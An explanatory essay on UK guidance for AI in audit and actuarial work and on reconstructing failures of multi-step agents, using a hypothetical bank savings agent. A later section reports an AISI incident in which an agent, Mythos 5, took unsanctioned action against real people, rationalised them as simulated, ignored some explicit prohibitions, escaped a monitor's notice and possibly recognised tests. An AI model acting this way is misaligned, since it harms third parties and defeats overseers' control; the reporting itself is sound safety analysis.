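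Suppose a software company sells a licence with three years of support for £90,000. If the licence and support are separate promises, worth £60,000 and £30,000, the company records £70,000 of revenue in the first year, which is the full price of the licence and a third of the price of the support. If they are a single promise that it fulfils evenly over three years, it records only £30,000. Treating a single promise as two can therefore overstate the first year's revenue by £40,000.

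The company has 2,000 contracts and has made this mistake in 50 of them, so its revenue is £2 million too high. The auditor has set materiality at £1 million. A language model can read all the contracts, and she could use it in two ways:

- **As a pointer.** She tests enough contracts by hand to support her opinion, and the model suggests a few more. Even if it misses all 50 errors, she has as much evidence as she would have had without it. A reference to the relevant clause is enough explanation.
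- **As evidence.** She relies on the model's reading of all 2,000 contracts and does no other test. If it finds 40 of the errors and the company corrects them, the remaining £400,000 is below materiality. If it finds only 20, the remaining £1.2 million is above it.

In the second case she has to know how often the model misses an error. If it finds only 40% of errors, the 20 it found suggest that about 30 remain. She also needs a trail from each conclusion to the wording of the contract, so that another auditor can repeat the reading. None of this requires explaining how the model works internally.

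The distinction is not always clear. The journal tool also points auditors to items to examine, but they need a reason for each flag because the reason determines what they check. And if auditors rely on a tool's selection to decide what not to examine, that selection becomes part of the evidence.

### Three risks and four groups of mitigations

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) identifies three risks to the quality of an audit:

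- **Deficient output.** A language model may invent or omit information, distort its meaning, reason badly or contradict itself. The user can also cause the problem. If an auditor asks a tool to assess a company's controls one by one and add up the results, it may miss a weakness that they share.
- **Misuse of output.** The output is sound, but the auditor misunderstands it. For example, a tool finds the leases in a set of contracts and summarises them. The auditor takes this for a summary of the whole contracts and misses an obligation for which the company should have set money aside.
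- **Non-compliant methodology.** The tool works and staff use it as instructed, but the firm's instructions produce an audit that falls short of the standards.

The last risk is greater with AI because its results are hard to compare with traditional evidence. If the auditor of the software company tests 100 random contracts by hand, she has about a 92% chance of finding at least one of the 50 errors, and can then estimate the total number. A language model reads every contract, but each reading is less reliable, and it may make the same mistake every time. The FRC thinks it may be impossible to compare the two numerically. It doesn't require the new procedure to be as persuasive as the old one, as long as the firm doesn't overstate how persuasive it is and the audit as a whole meets the standards. A firm may even accept a greater risk of wrong output from an AI procedure if the risk of a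 wrong audit opinion is lower than with the alternatives.

Firms can reduce the risk of deficient output in four ways. They can design the system well, for example by splitting a task into steps or having a second model review the first model's output. They can certify the system by testing it for a particular use before staff rely on it. They can train staff and set rules for using it. They can also have people review its output or oversee it as it runs.

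The right mix of testing and review is a matter of professional judgement. Good test results may justify a lighter review, but if auditors write their own prompts, central tests are a weaker guide to how the tool will perform, and the review may need to be heavier. According to the audit software vendor DataSnipper, firms most often asked the FRC how much review is appropriate and how accurate a tool must be. The FRC gives no fixed number for either.

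Firms usually can't inspect a language model's training data or internal logic. The FRC doesn't treat this as a reason to avoid the model, but it may mean that the firm should test more.

### Choosing which contracts to test

One of the two examples in the 2026 guidance is a tool that helps auditors choose which sales contracts to test. It works like this:

1. A program divides each contract into passages and gives each one a fixed identifier.
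2. A language model extracts passages that may indicate a risk of misstated revenue. Some need no interpretation, such as a refund clause or a contract length above a set limit.
3. The model evaluates the rest, with a separate prompt for each type of risk. One prompt might ask whether a licence and its support are separate promises. The model can look up technical material that the firm has collected, and it refers a question to the auditor if it isn't confident of the answer.
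4. An ordinary calculation combines the results into a risk score.
5. The auditor tests every contract whose score is above a threshold. She can see which risk indicators each contract had, and these partly determine which tests she does.

Suppose a refund clause scores 2 points, doubtful promises score up to 3, and the auditor tests contracts that score more than 4. A contract with both problems should score 5. If the model misjudges the promises and gives them only 1 point, the contract scores 3 and isn't tested. The auditor could look up the contract's indicators, but has no particular reason to. The fictional firm requires her only to check that the overall result fits what she knows about the company and to watch for signs of a wider problem as she tests, not to review each classification.

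The firm therefore relies heavily on testing the tool. It uses contracts from different sectors, contracts with varied terminology, and some deliberately ambiguous ones to check whether the model refers them to a person. This last test is important because a model that is confidently wrong won't refer the question to anyone.

To decide how good the tool must be, the firm starts with the assurance it needs about revenue and subtracts what its other procedures provide. The tool's selection and the tests on the selected contracts have to provide the rest. If the tool is weaker than the firm hoped, the firm can lower the threshold. In the example above, a threshold of 2 would catch the misjudged contract, but the auditor would have many more contracts to test.

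### Explanation and stated reasoning in the 2026 guidance

Explanation has a fairly small role in the 2026 guidance. The FRC suggests it mainly to stop auditors misinterpreting output, and gives the example of including "the chain of thought that led to the output", with references to the information considered. This wording implies that the written reasoning is faithful, but the experiments with planted hints give good reason to doubt that.

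The suggestion does less harm in this role than it might elsewhere. If the reasoning mentions only lease clauses, the auditor may notice that she doesn't have a summary of the whole contract, even if the reasoning isn't faithful in every detail. But she could easily take the reasoning as evidence that the output is correct, and the FRC doesn't warn against this.

The FRC gives more attention to traceability. In both examples, the model has to cite the passages it used, which the FRC expects to reduce fabrication and make review easier. In the contract example, the model must also identify the passages most relevant to its evaluation. An auditor can quickly check that a cited passage exists and supports the conclusion, but to check that it was the most relevant to the model's evaluation, someone would have to remove it and run the tool again.

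For systems with several components, the FRC suggests requiring the system to record its goal, current state and main intermediate outputs. The FRC says this is to keep the components on task. The record would also help someone reconstruct a run, but the FRC doesn't present it as an audit trail.

The 2026 guidance adds to the 2025 guidance rather than replacing it. Both of its examples refer firms to the earlier text for documentation. That text covers generative AI, and the documentation it describes includes a record of how a tool is appropriately explainable, so a firm that uses the contract tool should still keep that record. But in practice, the newer guidance makes it easier for a firm to argue that thorough testing justifies a limited explanation. Umesh (2026), in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*, reported in November that the FRC had since published separate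 guidance on how firms can stay independent when they use technology.

### When review becomes a formality

Human review is one of the four groups of mitigations, but a reviewer who trusts the tool may approve whatever it produces, a tendency known as automation bias. Clark told ICAEW he was disappointed to find this bias "buried in just a single paragraph" of the 2026 guidance, given how confidently AI tools present wrong answers. The FRC mentions it in several other places, but mostly to remind staff that it exists.

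The FRC gives a better answer in what it asks reviewers to do. In its other example, a language model summarises a year of board minutes to help the auditor spot risks. She must still read the minutes to check that the summary is complete and accurate, and look more closely at the cited passages if the summary surprises her or affects her assessment of risk. If a tool drafts a list of risks, the FRC suggests that she might identify some independently and compare them with the tool's. A reviewer with her own view is less likely to accept a wrong answer just because it reads well.

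But the summary is meant to let the auditor concentrate on the most relevant parts of the minutes, so anything the model wrongly leaves out will be in the parts she has least reason to read carefully. The FRC doesn't specify whether she should read the minutes before or after the summary, and a busy auditor will be tempted to start with the summary and skim the minutes.

The FRC also advises firms to consider stricter rules for a tool if reviewers may not reliably catch its errors. A firm could test this by planting mistakes in 30 summaries and counting how many its reviewers notice. If they notice nine, review catches only about 30% of such errors, and the firm needs better design or testing to deal with the rest. The FRC doesn't propose this test, but it would fit well with the monitoring the guidance recommends.

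In its announcement *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC stressed that the human auditor is always accountable. That accountability gives auditors a reason to review carefully, but it doesn't give them more time or make omissions easier to see.

### Actuaries must understand their models

The FRC also sets standards for actuaries, where it puts more weight on understanding. MacLeod explains in *Revised TAS 100* that Technical Actuarial Standard 100 (TAS 100) applies to members of the UK's actuarial profession who do technical actuarial work within the standard's UK scope. Under the standard, they "must ensure they understand the models" they use, including the models' limitations.

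The FRC's *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2024) describes two ways for an actuary to understand a model. She can read its code and parameters or, if it is too complex for that, study its behaviour with tools such as Shapley values. If she still can't understand it because of the AI techniques involved, she may be unable to comply with the standard and may need to reconsider whether the model is fit for purpose. She may need to understand more if the model is complex or could strongly affect the decisions of the people who use her work.

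The FRC doesn't explain why it is stricter with actuaries, but a sensible reason is that an auditor can check the contract tool's output against the contract, while an actuary has no document to check a forecast of next year's claims against. She therefore depends more on understanding how the model produced the forecast.

In one example, an actuary at a motor insurer compares the existing pricing model, a generalised linear model (a common form of regression), with four more complex ones:

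| Accuracy | Model | Explainable with extra tools | Understandable by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Model 1 | Moderately | Hardly |
| Second | Model 4 | Moderately | Moderately |
| Third | Model 2 | Very | Hardly |
| Fourth | Model 3 | Very | Moderately |
| Worst | Existing regression | Very | Very |

She recommends model 3, although only the existing model is less accurate. The committee that approves prices is used to the regression, so she rules out models 1 and 4 as less explainable. Model 2 is more accurate than model 3, but it relies more on explanation tools, which are themselves models with limitations.

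The ranks don't show how much accuracy the insurer gives up, which could be trivial or very expensive. She also rates explainability by asking whether the importance of each input, the interactions between inputs and the model's output "seem reasonable", which tests whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it is faithful to the model. A model could therefore lose marks for a real but surprising pattern, or gain them for a misleading explanation that looks sensible.

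In another example, an actuary considers a neural network that estimates how much an insurer should set aside for claims. She explains how inputs contribute to the result, but most of her additional safeguards are tests and controls. She records the random seeds so that a reviewer can repeat the calculation, and has a reserving expert and a machine learning expert review the work. When she later lets the network update itself, she sets a range of acceptable outputs and decides in advance what would make her stop the updates.

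The FRC's list, *General Technical Actuarial Standards (TAS 100) and Technical Actuarial Guidance (TAG)*, still includes the October 2024 guidance and has entries as recent as May 2026. The FRC has also consulted on changes to TAS 100 itself.

In November 2025, the International Actuarial Association (IAA), the worldwide body for actuarial associations, published papers on AI governance, documentation and testing. *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* recommends that the depth of testing reflect a model's risk, complexity and materiality. For instance, a model that makes underwriting decisions alone will probably need to meet a different standard from one that informs an underwriter. The association adds that some models may be inappropriate for uses that need a high level of explainability.

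Its suggested measures of explainability are less convincing. They include the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases by risk. A completely opaque model can have an excellent AUC, so a high AUC is not evidence that anyone can explain the model.

### Which of these texts are binding

| Text | Status |
|---|---|
| UK standards on auditing and on audit firms' quality management | Binding on audit firms |
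| FRC guidance on AI in audit, 2025 and 2026 | Advisory |
| TAS 100 | Binding on actuaries who do work within its scope |
| FRC guidance on actuarial models | Advisory ("persuasive not prescriptive") |
| IAA paper on testing | Educational, and expressly not a standard |

The 2025 guidance states that the FRC will assess audit firms only against the standards, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the 2026 guidance creates no new standards. A firm can therefore ignore both pieces of guidance and still comply, if it has sufficient evidence for its opinion and documents it properly. An actuary can also ignore the guidance on models, but she has less freedom because using a model she doesn't understand breaches TAS 100, even if its forecasts turn out to be right.

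## An agent that acts in several steps: reconstructing what it did and why

An agent can carry out its own decision, whereas an audit tool that flags a contract leaves the auditor to decide what to do about it. Suppose a customer tells her bank's savings agent in November, "Move £20,000 to the best rate you can find. I need it in March for a house deposit." The agent reads the request, searches for accounts, compares them, asks for her approval and transfers the money to a one-year fixed account that pays 4.6%. She will earn £100 more over the year than in the best easy-access account, which pays 4.1%, but her account doesn't allow withdrawals, so she can't pay her deposit in March.

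The bank now has to find out what the agent did, which step led to the bad result, and why the model took that step. The bank can answer the first question from a good record. To answer the second, it has to work out what would have happened if a step had gone differently. The third is the hardest, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what determined its choice.

### What the trace must record

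| Stage | What the agent did | What the trace must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Read the goal | Noted "best rate, £20,000" | The customer's exact words, the note, the model version and the bank's standing instructions |
| Search | Retrieved 30 accounts | The query, the full results and the time |
| Compare | Ranked the fixed account first | Everything the model received, its answer and any calculation |
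| Ask for approval | Showed her the provider, the rate and the amount | The exact screen, her response and when she gave it |
| Transfer | Sent £20,000 | The amount, the destination, the permission the agent relied on and the confirmation |

The comparison step received only the agent's note, which left out the March deadline. A reviewer who sees the step's output but not its input will find nothing wrong, because the agent was asked for the best rate and ranked it first. If she also sees the input, she can tell that the deadline was missing before the comparison began.

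In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such inputs matter. They recorded 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with software that sat between each agent and its language model and copied every request, reply and tool call. An AI tool then searched each record for the step that caused the failure. With the complete record, it found the right step in 30% of runs. This fell to 19% without the steps' inputs, and to 17% without the description of the system and its task as well.

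Ordinary monitoring data can be even less informative. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) used 216 artificial failures in which an agent chose the wrong record early and later updated it without any technical error. Five language models received only the fields that fit two common monitoring formats. They detected almost every failure but located its origin in at most 0.5% of cases. With the full record of the run, they located the origin in between 34% and 97% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers removed only the content of the agent's decisions, no model located the origin of any failure.

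The test's design partly explains that last result, because the failures came in pairs that differed only in the content of a decision. But the savings agent's failure also lay in the content of a decision. The search worked, the approval arrived and the payment went through, so a log of statuses would show five successes.

*When Agentic Executions Fail*, a 2026 paper on finding faults in running agents, lists other things a useful trace should show: which agent acted, what it handed to other agents, and what any guardrail decided. If the bank has a check against locking up money that a customer needs soon, the trace should show whether the agent's plan went through that check and what input the check received. The input matters because a check based on the agent's note instead of the customer's request would have approved the transfer.

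### Replaying the run with one fact changed

For a loan, a lender can find a counterfactual by changing an input and running the model again. The equivalent for an agent is a replay. The bank restores the agent to its state just before a chosen step, changes one fact and lets it continue with a simulated payment system, so that the test doesn't move real money. Here are invented results for the savings agent, with 50 replays of each version from the start of the comparison:

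| Version | Replays that chose the fixed account |
|---|---|
| Note as recorded | 46 |
| "Needs the money in March" added to the note | 4 |
| Note as recorded, with the withdrawal ban at the top of the product's entry | 41 |

The missing deadline clearly made the difference, while moving the withdrawal ban may have had no effect.

The bank needs the first row because agents don't reliably repeat themselves. If a run has ten steps, and each has a 0.9 probability of going as it did before, the whole path recurs only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), even when no facts are changed. A single replay that ends in the easy-access account is therefore weak evidence that the fact the bank changed made the difference. The bank can reduce this problem by starting the replay later in the run, since with three steps left the path recurs about 73% of the time. It should also count how often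 each final outcome occurs, rather than how often the path recurs, because the agent can reach the same account by several routes.

Once a replay departs from the original path, the agent may request information that the trace doesn't contain, such as the rate at a bank it didn't check the first time. That rate may have changed since the original run, so someone has to supply a plausible one, and the result then depends partly on their choice.

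The replays show that the choice depended on the missing deadline, but not why the agent left the deadline out of the note. To see how often this happens, the bank could replay the first step 50 times. If the agent omits the deadline in two replays, this customer was unlucky, but if that happens in 40, many other customers probably have the same problem. Neither result would explain what happened inside the model, but the bank would know whether to contact those customers.

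### Finding the decisive error

It is easy to choose which step to replay when the trace has five stages and the customer has named the problem. In a trace with a hundred steps, someone has to find it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the first large test of whether language models can do this. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together on questions that require web searches, files or calculations. Three experts labelled the agent responsible and the decisive step, which the researchers define as

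$$t^*=\min\{t: Z(\tau)=1\ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\}$$

Here *τ* is the run, and *τ*⁽ᵗ⁾ is the same run after someone corrects the mistake at step *t* and the later steps adjust to the correction. *Z* is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The decisive step is therefore the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

For the savings agent, that is the first step, when it wrote the incomplete note. Chen and colleagues use a different rule. If a later component was supposed to catch the mistake, they assign the failure to the point where that component missed it. If the bank had a checker that compared each proposal with the customer's original words, they would assign the failure to the checker, even though the agent made the original mistake. Both rules are reasonable, but a bank that compares error rates between suppliers needs to use the same rule for all of them.

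Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to find the mistake in a log. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for identifying which agent made the mistake, and was right 53.5% of the time. Reading step by step was best for identifying the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods identified the exact step with close to 0% accuracy.

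Results have since improved a lot. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps forward to check whether they affected the outcome. In one failed run, one agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the system gave the wrong count at step 19. The method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error, because the ranking was right.

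| Test | Correct agent or component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best 2025 methods | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Chen and colleagues' complete traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same traces, with replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro, DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Newer models account for part of the gain on Who&When. Repeatedly halving the log never found the exact step more than 24% of the time with GPT-4o, but it did so 37.5% of the time with Qwen3.8-Max. Replay helped only slightly on Chen and colleagues' traces, at least with the models and tool they used.

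The 80.3% in the last row is probably too optimistic for real failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro was built by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed. This makes the labels more certain, because the error that caused each failure is known. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the inserted errors can look different from ordinary text. In two of the agent systems, a simple word-based classifier found the faulty step in 95–100% of runs, even though it read each step by itself and so couldn't check it against the rest of the run.

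In one of those systems, the recorded reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error. Models fine-tuned on these runs located the error almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. General-purpose models lost at most nine points. DeFA uses general-purpose models, so this clue may not have helped it much, but a bank should still test any such tool on its own agent's natural failures.

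A tool that finds the exact step half the time is too unreliable to use for deciding who pays for a loss, but it could still save an investigator time. On Who&When, DeFA came within three steps of the correct one in 71.7% of cases, so an investigator could use its output to choose where to start reading and which steps to replay.

### An investigation of a real agent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used replay to investigate a serious incident in its tests. In July 2026, it gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network but left them with access to the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports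 that nobody suffered real-world harm.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 acted against a real person while describing that person as a simulated part of the test. The obvious explanation is that it made an honest mistake and would have stopped if it had known the truth. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation:

1. They took the record of the run just before a key action and condensed it into a summary, as agents routinely do when a task becomes too long to keep in full.
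2. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary. These stated or suggested that the person was real and had nothing to do with the test, and that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program with no internet access simulated the replies from its tools.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

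The researchers tested nine different numbers of clarifications, from none to 16, with 25 replays each. From about four clarifications on, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would be harmful and out of scope, yet even with all 16 it continued in every replay. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to proceed, it still continued in three of 25 replays.

So a lack of correct information can't be the whole explanation. The summary contained the facts, and the model could draw the right conclusion from them when asked, but its conduct didn't change. The prohibition had a much larger effect, cutting the number of replays in which the model continued from 25 to three. This is also the clearest comparison in the experiment, because only one thing changed. A bank might conclude that it should write limits into an agent's instructions instead of expecting the agent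 to infer them, and enforce them outside the model in case the agent ignores them.

The experiment can't show which clarification mattered most, because the researchers added them in randomly chosen bundles and averaged the results. The replays also differed from the original run. The agent's own summary had used words such as "persona" for real people, and the researchers replaced these with neutral terms in every version. That was sensible for testing the clarifications, but it means the experiment can't show how much the original wording contributed.

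When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the person was real, they identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the reasons it gave, all of which favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated. One was that the test had to have a reliable solution, so this person must be part of it, which assumes what it is meant to prove. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task.

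That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model, and they relied heavily on its written reasoning and its answers to questions. The results also depended on how the questions were worded. Six of the seven models compared often continued even though they had stated that a real person would be harmed. When the models were asked only whether the person was real, the mismatch between their answers and their actions remained clear for only three. All the replays concerned cybersecurity challenges, so they don't show how often an agent that handles savings would behave like this.

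Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned action in simulations, reaching the most serious stage in 60% of runs across a separate set of 100 scenarios. Several newer Anthropic models rarely or never reached that stage, but they were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had become safer or just better at recognising a test.

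### What UK authorities expect

US bank supervisors left agents out of their 2026 guidance on model risk, but the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, has addressed them. Its October paper, *AI in financial services* (2026), gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision, contact with industry and schemes for testing AI. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports the FCA's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

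The FCA also plans a framework that covers agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). For the savings agent, delegated authority is the hardest of the four. The customer authorised it to find a better rate for money she needed in March. Whether that covered a one-year account depends on her exact words, so if the bank kept only the note, it can't show that the agent stayed within its authority.

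In November the FCA published a statement, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions quickly and at scale. Firms have to identify which of these activities need the FCA's authorisation. A product may need it at launch or only later, as it develops. For example, a tool that only compares savings rates could fall under different rules once it can also move the money.

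O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*, adds that firms must communicate transparently. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) says that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. The Information Commissioner's Office similarly holds organisations responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they use. The bank therefore can't answer the customer's complaint by blaming the agent or its supplier.

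### When the supplier has the records

The bank may owe an explanation without having the evidence for it. How much evidence it has depends on who runs the agent:

| Arrangement | What the bank can record for itself |
|---|---|
| The bank builds the agent and rents the language model | Every request, reply and tool call, but perhaps only a summary of the model's reasoning |
| The bank buys a complete agent | What the agent shows the customer and what it does in the bank's systems |
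| The customer uses her own agent from a technology company | The payment instruction |

In the first case, the bank can install software like that of Chen and colleagues, which recorded each exchange without changing the agent. In the second, the bank may see the ranking of accounts but not the note that produced it. Chen and colleagues reviewed the 184 failures in Who&When, whose logs contain agents' outputs but not their inputs. They judged that a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of the failures.

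The third case may become common because the FCA is already talking to companies that want to offer personal agents to UK consumers. The customer's bank would see an instruction to send £20,000 to a genuine savings provider and would have little reason to stop it. Only the technology company could reconstruct why the agent chose that provider.

Even AISI needed help from its supplier, Anthropic, and the two agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted records while a larger group saw redacted versions. AISI also had the models' full reasoning, which commercial customers often can't get. A bank has less influence over a supplier than a government institute investigating a security incident does, so it should settle access before it launches the agent. The contract could require the supplier to keep complete traces for as long as customers can complain and to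 announce model changes. It could also require the supplier to keep old versions available for replay, because without them the bank can only test how a different model would have behaved.

The bank can compensate the customer without any of this, because her request and the terms of the fixed account are enough to show that the agent didn't do what she asked. The bank needs the rest of the trace to find the cause, prevent a repeat and recover the money from the supplier if the supplier was at fault.

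### Is a person's approval enough?

The savings agent asked the customer before it moved her money, and she agreed. But the screen showed only the provider, the rate and the amount, so she couldn't tell from it that she was giving up access to her deposit. This weakens the argument a firm might make that the agent's reasoning needs no explanation because the customer made the final decision.

The UK's data protection and audit regulators doubt that human review is worth much if the reviewer doesn't understand the system or trusts it too readily, and the best-known experiments support them. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events the aid didn't report, and followed its advice even when reliable instruments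 showed it was wrong.

Long agent runs are hard to check, even for experts who know that something went wrong. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent just over 84 hours on 184 failures, or nearly half an hour on each, and were still unsure about 15–30% of their labels. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators' agreement on the critical step was 0.91 for runs that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs that averaged 120, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A customer with an approval screen has only a few seconds to check the agent's work and, unlike these experts, has no reason to suspect a mistake.

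Her task is easier in one respect, because she only has to notice that the result is wrong for her, not find the faulty step. She knows more about the house deposit than any reviewer at the bank. An approval screen works well if it gives her facts she can compare with what she knows, such as "You can't withdraw this money until next November." A paragraph about why the agent considers this account the best could be less useful and more persuasive. Järviniemi and colleagues point to a similar problem with automated monitoring. In another incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. A person who relies on the agent's own explanation could make the same mistake.

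Asking for approval more often doesn't necessarily help. If the agent asks at each of ten steps, the customer will probably start to click without reading, and the request that matters will look like the other nine. It would be better to let the agent search and compare freely, and interrupt her only before it does something expensive or hard to reverse. It needs to ask before locking up £20,000 for a year, but hardly needs to before moving £50 between two of her own easy-access accounts, because she can move it back.

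The bank can also set limits that don't depend on anyone's attention. It could give the customer a separate field for the date she needs the money, and have an ordinary program block transfers to any account that matures after that date. The program would have stopped this transfer whatever the agent wrote in its note, and the bank could explain the refusal in one sentence. It wouldn't catch a mistake nobody had anticipated, such as choosing an account with a provider she has good reason to avoid. The bank therefore still needs her approval for large transfers, and a complete trace in case she approves the wrong one.
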